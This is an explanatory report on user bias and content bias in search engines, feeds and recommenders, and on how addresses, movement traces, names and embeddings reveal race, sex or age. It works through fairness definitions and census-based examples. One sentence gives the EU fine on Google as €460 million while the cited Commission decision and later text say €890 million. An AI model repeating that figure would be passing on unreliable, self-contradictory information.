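# User bias and content bias in search and recommendation, and how location and other proxies reveal protected attributes

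## What user bias and content bias are

Search engines, social media feeds and recommender systems choose a few items for each person from millions or billions and rank them. A system has user bias if it shows people different things because of their race, sex, age or religion, as when a job site offers women lower-paid posts than equally qualified men. It has content bias if it gives everyone results in which some things take up more space than they should. For example, a search engine has content bias if it shows everyone unjustifiably favourable results about a politician, and this would be true even if it had only one user. The terms come from *On Measuring Bias in Online Information* by Pitoura, Tsaparas and colleagues (2017), a short paper by computer scientists in Greece, France and Germany that proposes definitions and reports no experiments.

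Testing for user bias means comparing people with each other, while testing for content bias means comparing the results with an outside standard that somebody has to choose.

### How a ranking is made

The platform, meaning the company that runs such a system, starts from what it knows about the person and, in a search engine, the words the person typed. Google's public account of its search engine, *Automatically generating and ranking results*, lists among the inputs the words of the query, the relevance and usability of pages, the expertise of sources, and the searcher's location, settings and past searches. Someone in Chicago who types "football" will probably get American football and the Chicago Bears, while someone in London may get soccer and the Premier League. Such differences are a normal result of how the system works, and the term "user bias" covers only some of them.

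A feed usually has no query. Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, a course page for developers, describes a common design with three stages. First, a fast model narrows the full catalog to a smaller set of candidates (on YouTube, from billions of videos to hundreds or thousands). A more precise model then scores the candidates and picks about ten. The last stage adjusts the list, for instance by removing items the user has disliked or moving fresher ones up. Platforms can also use this stage to promote diversity or fairness.

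The code that X (2026) published for its "For You" feed follows this pattern. The system fetches the user's recent likes, replies and shares, and the accounts they follow. It collects recent posts from those accounts and adds posts from the rest of the network whose embedding (a list of numbers that represents a post or a user) best matches the user's own. Filters remove duplicates, old posts and posts by blocked authors. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, then predicts how likely the user is to like each post, reply to it, share it, block its author and so on. The post's score is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by a weight, which is negative for blocking, muting and reporting. If, to use invented numbers, a like has weight 1, a reply 5 and a block −20, then a post with a 10% chance of a like, 4% of a reply and 0.5% of a block scores 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.10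 = 0.20. After some adjustments, such as lowering the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, the system sorts the posts by score and keeps the top ones, in order, as the ranking.

Sorting by score and cutting off the list can themselves affect how groups are represented. *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) gives an admissions example with four men and four women. Each applicant's score is the sum of a school grade and two test results, all on a scale from 1 to 5, and the university interviews the top four. These four are three men and one woman, with scores of 14, 12, 11 and 10. The next applicant, a woman, has 8. The formula doesn't include sex, yet women make up half of the applicants and only a quarter of the interview list. Swapping the fourth and fifth applicants would make the interview list half women and lower its total score by two points.

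### The 2017 definitions

Pitoura and colleagues define bias separately for each topic, because a platform may be biased on one and unbiased on another. A topic can be as broad as politics or as narrow as a single query. Their definitions use two kinds of attribute. A protected attribute, such as race or sex, describes the user and should not influence what the user sees. Differentiating attributes describe the results, such as an article's stance on gun control, the party it concerns, or the sex of the people in a list of famous people.

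User bias exists when users' protected attributes influence the results they receive. This can happen even if the platform doesn't use or hold those attributes, because another feature, such as home location, can act as a proxy for them. Google states that it does not design its search systems to infer race, religion or political affiliation. Even without such a design, results could differ between racial, religious or political groups.

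The definition has two versions, a distinction made throughout the literature on algorithmic fairness. Individual fairness means that similar people get similar treatment, while group fairness means that each group as a whole gets treatment similar to that of the other groups.

For individual user bias, take two users, u₁ and u₂, who receive the lists R₁ and R₂. Let D measure how far apart two lists are, and d how far apart two users are for the topic at hand. The platform is free of individual user bias if, for every pair of users,

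D(R₁, R₂) ≤ d(u₁, u₂).

In a job search, two people with the same qualifications are at distance zero, whatever their sex, so they must get the same list. People who differ a little may get slightly different lists. The rule has the same form as an older one for classifiers, programs that sort people into classes such as "hire" and "reject". As Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika (2021) explain it in *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations*, the distance between two people's outcomes may not exceed the distance between the people.

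Group user bias is measured as the distance between two representative lists, one made by merging all the lists that members of the protected group receive and the other by merging the lists that everyone else receives. The platform is free of group user bias if that distance is no larger than a small tolerance ε. Pitoura and colleagues also mention an alternative to merging, which requires that any given list be equally likely to reach a member of either group.

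Content bias is defined by comparing a user's list with an ideal unbiased ranking, the "ground truth", instead of with another user's list. Again, the distance must stay within ε. An unbiased page covers each aspect of a topic in proportion, whereas a diverse page includes something on every aspect, even the rarest. *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results* (2022) follows an older usage in which "content bias" concerns the text of the retrieved documents and "indexical bias" concerns the selection of items. The 2017 sense of content bias includes both.

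To get numbers out of these definitions, let P(u, a) be the share of user u's top results that have the value a of the differentiating attribute. Let T(a) be the share of a in the reference distribution, the mix that counts as unbiased. Then

content bias for u = the largest |P(u, a) − T(a)| over all values a,

user bias between u₁ and u₂ = the largest |P(u₁, a) − P(u₂, a)| over all values a.

If three parties stand at 50, 30 and 20 per cent in the polls and have 40, 25 and 35 per cent of the results, the gaps are 10, 5 and 15 points, and content bias is 0.15. The formula for user bias has no reference distribution, so people who disagree about what a fair page about an election would look like can still agree on whether two voters saw the same mix. When P is a plain share of the top results, neither formula accounts for order, so a page with its favourable articles at the top gets the same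 value as a page with them at the bottom, although readers attend mostly to the first few positions.

### Seven results out of ten

For example, two equally large groups of users, A and B, enter a query that returns ten articles, each either for or against some proposal. The reference is 50/50. If both groups get seven articles in favour, their share is 0.7 against a reference of 0.5, so content bias is 0.2 for each group. User bias is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 because the results are equally skewed for both groups.

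If A instead gets seven articles in favour and B gets three, each group is still 0.2 away from the reference, in opposite directions, and user bias is 0.4. The pooled results of all users contain ten articles in favour out of twenty, which matches the reference exactly.

| In favour, group A | In favour, group B | User bias | Content bias, A | Content bias, B | Content bias, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
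| 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |

Each group's deviation from the reference in the table can be written with its sign, as +0.2 or −0.2. User bias is the difference between the two deviations and pooled content bias is their average, so opposite deviations cancel in the average but add up in the difference. User bias therefore can never exceed the sum of the two groups' content biases, and a platform that kept every group close to the reference would also keep the groups close to each other. The reverse does not hold, because two groups can get identical pages that are far from the reference.

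Pooling is riskier still when the groups are unequal in size. Suppose group A has 80 per cent of the users and 55 per cent of the articles they see are in favour, while group B has 20 per cent of the users and 30 per cent of the articles they see are in favour. The pooled share is 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.50. This is an even split, although the majority's share is 0.05 too high and the minority's is 0.2 too low.

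### Both at once: echo chambers and segregation

Pitoura and colleagues use the term "combined user and content bias" for cases where a platform over-represents one side of a topic to one population, as when Democrats get more pro-Clinton articles than Republicans do. They connect it with echo chambers, in which like-minded people hear their own beliefs repeated and amplified. Similar people tend to write, read and prefer material that leans their way. A system that learns from this material returns more of it, and the lean may grow with each round. To detect this bias, one must compare each group's representative list with the reference separately, because the pooled figure can be zero even when the bias is present.

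How narrow people's information diets are varies by platform. In *Quantifying Biases in Online Information Exposure*, Nikolov, Lalmas and colleagues (2018) analyzed a massive dataset of web traffic and found that search led people to a diverse set of sources, while traffic from social media tended to go to a few popular ones. For news sites alone, traffic was more concentrated on the top sites, and the platforms differed less. The data are old and cover only part of the combined case, because someone can read a narrow range of sites that is unrelated to party or race.

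The seven-and-three pattern also appears outside politics, for example with employers in place of articles. In *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation*, Wu, Mitra and colleagues (2022) imagine a job portal that steers Black job seekers towards Black-owned businesses and White job seekers towards White employers. The portal would be segregating the labour market even if every type of employer got its due share of recommendations overall and every candidate got a full list of jobs.

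Wu and colleagues define six measures by pairing individual users, groups of users or all users with either individual items or groups of items. Each measure averages the squared gap between the exposure items get (the attention their position is likely to attract) and the exposure they should get. In a toy example, they construct six job recommenders that score about the same on the measure for individual users and individual items but differ on the other five.

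Substituting the shares from the worked example for exposure shows why. When both groups of users get seven articles in favour, the measure for groups of users and groups of items is 0.2² = 0.04, and so is the measure for all users and groups of items. When one group gets seven and the other three, the first measure is still 0.04, but the second is 0. So the first measure alone cannot distinguish a shared skew from opposite skews, and the second alone gives 0 both for opposite skews and for no skew.

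### Consumers, suppliers and the people in the results

Much of the research on recommenders instead classifies unfairness by who bears it. Burke (2017), in *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, distinguished fairness to consumers, who receive the recommendations, from fairness to providers, who offer the items and benefit when someone chooses one. This report calls providers suppliers. A bank that recommends its own credit offers needs to consider fairness only to consumers. On Kiva, a site where people make interest-free loans to entrepreneurs in poorer countries, only fairness to suppliers would matter, in Burke's view, because the lenders are in effect donors. A rental site may need to be fair to both groups. Minority applicants should see properties similar to those white applicants see, and minority landlords should get well-qualified tenants at the same rate as white landlords.

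User bias is close to consumer-side unfairness, but not identical to it. The 2017 definitions compare the lists that groups receive, and two groups can receive identical lists that are much less useful to one of them. If a music service recommended the same mainstream hits to everyone, user bias in the 2017 sense would be zero, even though the service would be worse for listeners with other tastes. The wider sense of user bias therefore also includes differences in how well a system serves people.

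Content bias is further from supplier-side unfairness. The two can coincide when the differentiating attribute is a trait of the suppliers. In the admissions example, the applicants are the ranked items, and women's share of the interview list is 0.25 below their share of the pool. That gap measures both content bias and unfairness to suppliers. But Burke points out that a recommender can produce a diverse list by showing the same diverse items to everyone. Suppose half of a service's recommended songs should be by women, and half are, but always by the same five singers. Content bias is then zero, even though the service never recommends any of the other women in its catalogue.

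Small differences in score can also lead to larger differences in attention. In a ten-item example by Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika, the protected items score 0.33 on average and the others 0.35. Discounting each item for its position in the list puts the protected items about 25 per cent behind.

Bias can also affect people who neither receive the results nor supply them. When a page of news about a politician is slanted, the readers are the consumers and the news sites are the suppliers, but the politician is neither. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) counts such people as "subjects", a separate group of stakeholders that includes communities caught up in the events an article describes. Content bias covers subjects, whereas a scheme with only consumers and suppliers leaves them out.

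Content bias need not involve a protected group. Pitoura and colleagues give the example of a search engine that favours its own services. This bias doesn't depend on anyone's race or sex, and every user may see the same page. In July 2026 the European Union fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), Google gives its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results more prominence than similar services from other firms, which the Act forbids to the large platforms it designates as gatekeepers. One could extend supplier-side fairness to these rival firms, since they are suppliers, much as Burke extends it to new sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy.

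*Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services in EU search*, from the trade publication PPC Land, reports that the Commission's decision took ranking to mean every form of relative prominence, including pictures, the amount of information displayed and what users can do on the page. A tally of who holds the top ten places would miss most of that. The Commission also held that it did not have to prove harm. Google disputes the decision. PPC Land's *Google weighs appeal says 890 million euro EU fine kills search* quotes Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, as saying that this way of applying the Act "continues to break everyday products".

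Research on serving several parties at once is unfinished. *Equity by Design?* (2026) combines fairness to producers, fairness to groups of consumers and the platform's business constraints in one optimisation problem to study how they trade off against one another. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026), a thesis that examines a wide range of fairness measures, still lists fairness among multiple stakeholders as future work.

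### Where the definitions need a judgement

Individual user bias depends on how the distance d between users is defined, and the formula accepts any definition. In Burke's example of a job site, male users might click more optimistically on high-paying jobs. If clicks count towards similarity, a man and a woman with the same qualifications but different clicking habits are different users, and the site may send them different jobs without being biased. If only qualifications count, the same two lists are evidence of bias. Asking which list is better doesn't settle the matter, since some people prefer a lower salary with flexible hours or a shorter commute. Burke's answer is that the operator must name salary as the outcome that matters and control its distribution across protected groups, which is a policy decision that goes beyond users' preferences.

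Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika add that the distance has to fit the task, because two people may be alike as college applicants but not as borrowers. They suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation could supply the distance, and that it should be public and open to revision. Without an agreed distance, the individual definition is hard to apply to a real platform.

Group measures avoid having to decide which individuals are similar, but they can miss unfair treatment of individuals. If a site shuffled the job lists among all its women, so that the nurse got the welder's list and the welder got the accountant's, the women's representative list would not change, and neither would group user bias. The corresponding problem in selection is worse because someone can exploit it. An employer could meet a quota by deliberately picking the less qualified members of the protected group,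 and so build a bad track record for the group. One fix is equal opportunity, which requires that qualified members of each group have the same chance of the good outcome, but someone must then decide who is qualified, which brings back part of the difficulty with individual fairness.

Content bias is hard to measure because the result depends on the reference chosen. Seven favourable articles out of ten give a content bias of 0.2 if the reference is 50/50, 0 if it is 70/30, and 0.2 in the opposite direction if it is 90/10. Pitoura and colleagues call defining this reference, or ground truth, the most formidable task in the field. Polls or the platform's own stock of material can supply a reference for some topics. Panels of ordinary people are a doubtful substitute because they may dismiss as biased whatever contradicts their beliefs. For the near term, they recommend comparing two platforms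 with each other, or a platform with traditional media. This can show that one search engine leans further than another, but not how far either is from neutral.

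## How location and other features reveal a protected attribute

A home address can serve as a proxy for race because people of different races often live in different places. Where they do, address and race are statistically dependent, meaning that learning a person's address changes the probability that they are of a given race. Researchers call the information about race that an address carries "leakage".

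Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika also use the term "redundant encoding" for cases where other features in the data encode the protected attribute too, so hiding the attribute itself is often not enough to make the output fair. Their example is a ZIP code in which most residents belong to one ethnic group.

A system can show racial groups different things without guessing anyone's race. Suppose people in one neighbourhood click more often on ads for warehouse jobs, and the system learns to show more of those ads there. If most people in the neighbourhood are Black, Black users as a group will see more of these ads, even though some of them have never clicked on one.

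### A city with one segregated neighbourhood

In a hypothetical city of 100,000 people, 30 per cent belong to group A. One neighbourhood has 20,000 residents, and 80 per cent of them (16,000) belong to A. The other 14,000 members of A make up 17.5 per cent of the 80,000 people in the rest of the city. Someone who knows nothing about a resident should estimate a 30 per cent chance that the resident belongs to A. Knowing where the resident lives changes that estimate to 80 per cent for someone in the neighbourhood and 17.5 per cent for someone outside it.

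The simplest way to use this information is to guess that everyone in the neighbourhood belongs to A and nobody else does. This guess correctly identifies 16,000 of the 30,000 members of A (53 per cent) and wrongly flags 4,000 of the 70,000 other residents (5.7 per cent). Overall, it is right for 82 per cent of the city's residents.

Accuracy of this kind is the most familiar measure of leakage, but it can mislead. Guessing that nobody belongs to A is already right for 70 per cent of the city, and would be right for 95 per cent if A made up only 5 per cent. Accuracy can also miss leakage altogether. If the neighbourhood were 45 per cent A instead of 80, "not A" would still be the better guess for every resident, so knowing the neighbourhood would not raise accuracy above 70 per cent.

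The balanced error rate avoids this problem by giving both groups equal weight, whatever their size. It averages the share of A that the guess misses and the share of the others that it wrongly flags, here (46.7 + 5.7) / 2 = 26 per cent. Guessing at random, or giving everyone the same label, results in 50 per cent, and a perfect guess results in 0. In the variant with 45 per cent, flagging everyone in the neighbourhood has a balanced error rate of 43 per cent, which is below 50 and so shows leakage that accuracy does not.

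Mutual information measures leakage without requiring a yes-or-no guess. It starts from the uncertainty, or entropy, about membership. If a share p of people belong to the group, the entropy in bits is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Membership in A has an entropy of 0.88 bits across the city, 0.72 within the neighbourhood and 0.67 outside it. The last two figures average 0.68 bits when weighted by population. Learning whether someone lives in the neighbourhood therefore removes about 0.20 of the 0.88 bits, or 23 per cent of the uncertainty about whether they belong to A.

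| Measure | Neighbourhood unknown | Neighbourhood known |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of belonging to A | 30% | 80% or 17.5% |
| Accuracy of the best guess | 70% | 82% |
| Balanced error rate | 50% | 26% |
| Remaining uncertainty | 0.88 bits | 0.68 bits |

With hundreds of features, nobody can work out the best guess by hand, so researchers train a program to guess each person's group from the features. They train it on people whose group they know and test it on people it has not seen. If it beats chance on the new people, the features reveal information about the group. If it doesn't, the features may reveal nothing, or the program may be too weak to find the pattern. The program's accuracy therefore gives only a lower bound on how much the features reveal.

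### What the 2020 census shows

For decades, sociologists have measured segregation with indices that also measure leakage. The index of dissimilarity, D, compares how two groups spread across neighbourhoods. Each neighbourhood has a gap, which is the absolute difference between the share of group A that lives there and the share of everyone else that lives there. D is half the sum of these gaps. In the invented city, 53.3 per cent of A and 5.7 per cent of the others live in the neighbourhood, and D is 0.476.

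The lowest balanced error rate possible from the neighbourhood alone is (1 − D) / 2, because the best rule flags everyone who lives where A is over-represented. For the invented city this again gives 26 per cent. The formula holds for any number of neighbourhoods, so published segregation figures give an upper limit on how well an address reveals race.

Logan and Stults (2021), in *Metropolitan Segregation*, calculated D for US metropolitan areas from the 2020 census, on a scale from 0 to 100. Between Black and white residents it averaged 55, down from 77 in 1980. The balanced error rate when guessing which of the two groups someone belongs to from their neighbourhood alone therefore rose from 11.5 to 22.5 per cent. An American address is a weaker clue to whether someone is Black or white than it was in 1980, but still a stronger one than the neighbourhood in the example.

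D varies widely between cities. It was 76.6 in Newark, 74.5 in Detroit and 73.8 in Chicago, for an error rate of 12 or 13 per cent. In metropolitan areas where less than 5 per cent of the population is Black, D averaged 34, for an error rate of 33 per cent. The same location feature will therefore reveal much more about a platform's users in some cities than in others. Hispanic and Asian residents are less segregated from white residents, with average D values of about 45 and 40, which have changed little since 1980.

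Even where neighbourhoods are strongly segregated, location rarely reveals a person's race with certainty. According to Logan and Stults, the typical Black resident of a metropolitan area lives in a neighbourhood that is 41 per cent Black, 34 per cent white and 17 per cent Hispanic, while the typical white resident's neighbourhood is 9 per cent Black. Someone who knew only people's neighbourhoods would therefore estimate, on average, a 41 per cent chance of being Black for Black residents and a 9 per cent chance for white residents. Over millions of users, though, that difference is more than enough to produce different average results for the two groups.

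Residential segregation also fell for all ethnic groups in England and Wales between the 1991 and 2021 censuses, according to the Royal Geographical Society's *England and Wales are more ethnically diverse and less segregated than ever*.

### From city to block

Platforms often know a user's location only roughly. An internet (IP) address, for example, may point to a city but not a street. How much a rough location reveals depends on the scale at which people are segregated. Theil's H, another segregation index, suits this question because it can be split into contributions from each scale. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Housing Patterns and the Multi-Group Entropy Index* also calls it the information theory index. H is the share of uncertainty about a person's group that knowing their neighbourhood removes, so it is 0.23 in the invented city.

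Carlson, Logan and Won (2026), in *The Changing Spatial Pattern of Metropolitan Racial Segregation, 1900-2020*, calculated H between Black and white residents of American metropolitan areas, down to census areas smaller than a typical neighbourhood. Average H rose from 0.217 in 1900 to 0.739 in 1960, then fell to 0.389 in 2020. They then divided each total among four scales of segregation: between the city and its suburbs, between suburbs, between neighbourhoods in the city, and between neighbourhoods within a suburb. Multiplying each scale's share by the total gives roughly how much of the uncertainty about a resident's race that level of detail removes for someone who already knows the metropolitan area.

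| What is known about the address | 1940 | 1960 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City or suburbs | 1% | 8% | 6% |
| City, or which suburb | 3% | 14% | 19% |
| Neighbourhood | 60% | 74% | 39% |

In 1940, a resident's town revealed almost nothing about whether they were Black or white, while their neighbourhood revealed a great deal. By 2020, the town gave about half as much information as the neighbourhood. Part of this change came from white families moving to the suburbs after 1950, and the rest from suburbs differing from one another in racial make-up. Recording a user's town instead of their neighbourhood would therefore remove only about half of the leakage today, compared with nearly all of it in 1940.

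The more precise a user's location, the more it reveals about protected attributes such as race. In *Reevaluating the Spatial Scale of Residential Segregation*, Lichter, Parisi and colleagues (2024) compared census tracts, which typically hold up to about 4,000 people, with the blocks inside them. They found that roughly 40 per cent of the segregation between Black and white residents was between blocks in the same tract. A system that groups users by tract misses this part, but one that uses exact coordinates can detect it if it has either census counts for each block or enough users there to learn how the block differs from its neighbours. A ZIP code usually covers more people than a tract, so it tends to reveal less than a tract or exact coordinates.

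### From leakage to unequal selection

Leakage does not itself harm anyone, since a platform may hold everyone's address and never use it. But leakage determines how unequal the results could become if a system did use the features. Feldman and colleagues worked out this relation for yes-or-no decisions.

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) starts from a rule of thumb in American employment law. A selection process has disparate impact if the protected group's selection rate is at most 80 per cent of the other group's. A firm that hires 30 per cent of its white applicants and 20 per cent of its Black applicants meets that definition, since 20/30 is 0.67. The rule depends only on outcomes, so it applies whether the firm used race itself or a proxy with the same effect.

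They then read the selection rule backwards, as a guess about group membership. Anyone the firm selects counts as a guess of "majority", and anyone it rejects counts as a guess of "minority". Let β be the share of the minority that the firm selects and π the share of the majority. The guess is wrong for the selected minority applicants and the rejected majority applicants, so its balanced error rate is

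(β + 1 − π) / 2.

Disparate impact means that β is at most 0.8π, or equivalently that π is at least 1.25β. Putting this into the formula shows that the balanced error rate can be no higher than

1/2 − β/8.

So every selection rule with disparate impact is also a guesser that does at least this well. Conversely, if a guesser's error is at or below the threshold, a firm could select exactly the people it labels "majority", and the outcome would have disparate impact. Here β is the minority selection rate under this rule.

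If a platform in the invented city shows a job ad to everyone except residents of the segregated neighbourhood, the ad reaches 47 per cent of group A and 94 per cent of everyone else, a ratio of 0.5. Group membership can be predicted from neighbourhood with a balanced error rate of 26 per cent, far below the threshold of 44 per cent for β = 0.47.

The result also gives a test that doesn't require access to the firm's algorithm. An inspector trains the best possible guesser of the protected attribute on the features the firm uses. Suppose its balanced error rate is 48 per cent and the firm selects 40 per cent of minority applicants. The threshold at that selection rate is 45 per cent. Because the guesser's error rate is above it, no rule that uses those features and selects 40 per cent of minority applicants can have disparate impact. Feldman and colleagues tried the test on records of 118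 firefighters who had taken a promotion exam, 1,000 German credit applicants and 48,842 American adults. When the test cleared a data set, none of three standard classifiers produced disparate impact on it.

The test is less useful when a firm selects few people. With β at 10 per cent instead of 40, the threshold rises to 48.75 per cent, so a balanced error rate of 48 per cent is no longer enough to clear the data. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) shows that a rule can have disparate impact with a balanced error rate as close to 50 per cent as one likes. For example, a rule that selects 1 per cent of the majority and nobody from the minority has a balanced error rate of 49.5 per cent. Feldman and colleagues noted that a firm could exploit this by interviewing many minority applicants without hiring them, which lowers β and makes its discrimination harder to detect.

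Search engines, feeds and ads normally have low selection rates. An ad may reach one user in a thousand, and a ranking shows ten items out of millions. At such rates, features that barely reveal a protected attribute can still permit a large relative gap between groups. The test also depends on how accurately the guesser predicts the attribute, because data that passes with a weak guesser may fail with a stronger one. A platform's own model may well be stronger than the inspector's.

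### Movement traces

Removing the home address from a user's record does little to hide where the user lives if the record contains other locations. In *Explore Spatiotemporal and Demographic Characteristics of Human Mobility via Twitter*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2015) used more than 300 million tweets with coordinates from the first half of 2013. They grouped each user's tweets from between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m. by proximity and treated the most frequent spot as home. They could then look up the racial make-up of the surrounding census tract.

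A still simpler method uses every place a person visits. *FindYou* (Riederer, Echikson and colleagues, 2015) presents a website where people could import their location history from Instagram, Twitter or Foursquare and see what could be inferred from it. For race, income and age, the site averages the census make-up of all the tracts a person has visited and guesses the largest category. Riederer and colleagues chose this method because users could understand it, and they did not expect every guess to be right.

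In the invented city, the site would wrongly guess "not A" for a member of group A who lives in the segregated neighbourhood and spends half of the time elsewhere, because that person's average is (80 + 17.5) / 2 = 49 per cent. A trained guesser would do better, since it could learn that 49 per cent is far above normal for people from the rest of the city.

Groups can also differ in how people move, apart from where they go. Riederer, Zimmeck and colleagues (2015), in *I Don’t Have a Photograph, but You Can Have my Footprints*, collected 35 million photo locations from 118,374 Instagram users. Paid annotators used photos to label the apparent ethnicity of about a thousand users in the New York and Los Angeles areas. The researchers then compared how far people travelled in a day. The distances differed significantly in 8 of 18 comparisons between white users and a minority, with white users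 often travelling farther, but in only 1 of 18 comparisons between minorities. Among 241 users labelled by sex, women travelled shorter distances at night than men.

These are differences between groups, and the paper gives no figure for how often someone could correctly guess an individual's ethnicity from them. The labels are also uncertain, because annotators agreed only moderately on ethnicity in New York and seem to have recorded many white Hispanic users as white. The study supports the claim that movement carries information about ethnicity, but it doesn't establish how much.

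A larger set of phone data suggests that the places people visit outside their own neighbourhood reveal some of the same information as where they live. Liao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Limited Mobility on the Experienced Segregation of Foreign-Born Minorities*, followed about 320,000 devices in Sweden over seven months of 2019. They scored each person's surroundings on a scale where 0 matches the national mix of native-born and foreign-born people and 1 means contact with only one group. The score fell from 0.39 at home to 0.05 in daily activities for people from mostly native-born areas, but only from 0.38 to 0.30 for people from areas with many residents born outside Europe.

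To find out why, Liao and colleagues replaced every destination with a random one of the same type within a kilometre, such as one café for another. The score for people from foreign-born areas fell only to 0.23. When they also gave everyone the same typical distances from home, it fell to 0.07. Short trips therefore explain most of the pattern. They also contribute to leakage, because someone who shops and works near home reveals their neighbourhood through those places too. The phones didn't record anyone's country of birth, and the groups are people from different kinds of area, so the study can't show how well a trace identifies an individual immigrant.

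Newer research tries to extract more information from the order of a person's trips. *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals* (2025) turns each trace into a graph in which points are trip purposes, such as work or shopping, and arrows connect one trip to the next. The graph could reveal information about a person even without place names. The paper also warns that models of this kind are hard to transfer between settings.

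### Names, text and devices

First names reveal sex and, less obviously, age. Luo and colleagues used American birth records to show that 73 per cent of people named Jeff were born between 1956 and 1971, and 83 per cent of people named Mia were born after 2000. To infer sex, they used a list of names from Facebook that had earlier been 96 per cent accurate on that site.

Surnames carry information about ethnicity, and researchers often combine them with location. Luo and colleagues used BISG, which estimates the probability of each race from a surname and a place of residence. *Case Study* (2025) used a neural network on names and locations to estimate the race of property owners across New York State, because public records usually omit race. The researchers wanted to study inequality by comparing owners with residents in each tract. A platform that has its users' names and addresses has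 the same kind of information, even if no one there intends to estimate race.

Ordinary writing can reveal its author's traits. Someone who writes "outwith" for "outside" probably learned English in Scotland, and someone who mentions a school reunion may reveal an approximate age. In the United States, "she be working" for a habitual action is a feature of African American English, although many Black Americans do not use it and some other people do. A large language model can infer such traits without a separate program for each one, because the text it learned from links expressions to places, ages and communities. A search query or a post can therefore reveal these traits even when the platform has removed its author's name and location.

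A user's device tends to indicate more about income than about a protected attribute directly. Riederer, Echikson and colleagues cite 2012 press reports that a travel site had shown Mac users more expensive hotels and that a retailer had apparently varied its online prices according to a customer's estimated distance from a rival's shop. Neither firm needed to consider race to do this, but where income or distance to shops differs between racial groups, prices that depend on them will differ too.

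### Weak clues combined

Features that each reveal little can reveal a lot together. Suppose that 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of everyone else have some trait, such as using a particular app. Guessing "A" for everyone with the trait has a balanced error rate of 40 per cent, much worse than guessing from the neighbourhood in the example. With eleven such traits, unrelated to each other within each group, guessing "A" for anyone who has more than half of them lowers the error rate to 25 per cent, slightly better than guessing from the neighbourhood. With 25 traits the error rate is 15 per cent, and with 101 it is about 2 per cent.

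Weak clues can also add information to strong ones. If a particular language setting is three times as common on phones in group A as among everyone else, seeing it triples the odds that the user belongs to group A. This raises the estimated probability from 80 to 92 per cent for someone in the segregated neighbourhood, and from 17.5 to 39 per cent for someone elsewhere in the city.

Both calculations assume that the features are independent within each group, but real features overlap. A ZIP code, an IP address and a favourite supermarket may all point to the same neighbourhood, so the second and third add little to the first. Each new feature usually adds less than in these examples. But platforms have many features to draw on, and a viewing or listening history alone can contain thousands.

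## How recommenders learn protected attributes from behaviour

A recommender can encode its users' sex or age even if its only data is a record of who clicked what. Men and women, or younger and older people, often differ in what they watch, read and listen to, so a system that learns to predict their choices also learns these differences. Researchers have found that this information leaks into user embeddings, item embeddings and recommendation lists.

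### Matrix factorisation step by step

The record of clicks is like a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most cells are empty because each user has seen only a small part of the catalogue. Matrix factorisation, a method that many recommenders build on, predicts the missing values.

The recommender gives every user and every item an embedding, which is often a list of 10 to 100 numbers. To predict how much a user will like an item, it multiplies each number in the user's embedding by the corresponding number in the item's embedding and adds up the products. For example, if each embedding has only two numbers, a user at (2, −1) gets a score of 2 × 1.5 + (−1) × 0.5 = 2.5 for a film at (1.5, 0.5) and a score of −3 for a film at (−1, 1), so the system recommends the first film.

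The system starts with random numbers and corrects them each time a prediction is wrong. Suppose a user is at (0.5, 0.1) and a film is at (0.4, 0.2), so the predicted interest is 0.22, but the user liked the film and the right answer was 1. The system then adds a small multiple of each embedding to the other. If the multiple is a tenth of the error, the user moves to (0.53, 0.12), the film moves to (0.44, 0.21), and the prediction rises to 0.26. After many passes through the data, people who like the same films have received similar corrections and end up close together, as do films that the same people like.

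Suppose that women in the data like romantic films somewhat more than men do. The system has no data on anyone's sex, but it places fans of romance towards one side of the space, and more of them are women. The average woman therefore has a different position from the average man, and the line between the two averages is a direction along which the sexes differ on average.

In an invented example, women average 0.3 and men −0.3 on each of two numbers in the embedding, with individuals normally distributed around their group's average with a standard deviation of 0.5. Guessing "woman" for everyone above zero on one of the numbers, and "man" for everyone else, is right 73 per cent of the time. If the two numbers vary independently within each sex, guessing from their sum is right 80 per cent of the time. The direction that best separates the sexes runs diagonally between the two numbers, so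 neither number encodes sex on its own, and if one were deleted, the other would still predict sex with 73 per cent accuracy.

Embeddings are usually hard to interpret, but in *Modular Debiasing of Latent User Representations in Prototype-based Recommender Systems*, Melchiorre, Masoudian and colleagues used a kind of matrix factorisation that makes them easier to understand. Each number in a user's embedding measures how similar that user is to one of 42 "prototype" users that the system constructs during training. The researchers trained it on MovieLens-1M, a public set of a million film ratings whose users also stated their sex, age and occupation.

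On average, women were most similar to a prototype associated with *An Affair to Remember* and *Gone with the Wind*, and least similar to one associated with *Aliens* and *The Terminator*. Men were most similar to a prototype associated with *Star Wars* and *Back to the Future*, and least similar to one associated with *Penny Serenade* and *Charade*. When Melchiorre and colleagues ranked all the prototypes by similarity to each sex, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.40, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. The system had no information about users' sex during this training.

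### Whether leakage is inevitable

In *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*, Resheff, Elazar and colleagues (2018) argue that any useful recommender must reveal information about traits that shape taste. Their proof uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Knowing a user's sex removes some of the uncertainty about whether the user will like an item, and so does the recommender's prediction. If the two reductions add up to more than the total uncertainty, they must overlap, so the prediction must contain information about sex.

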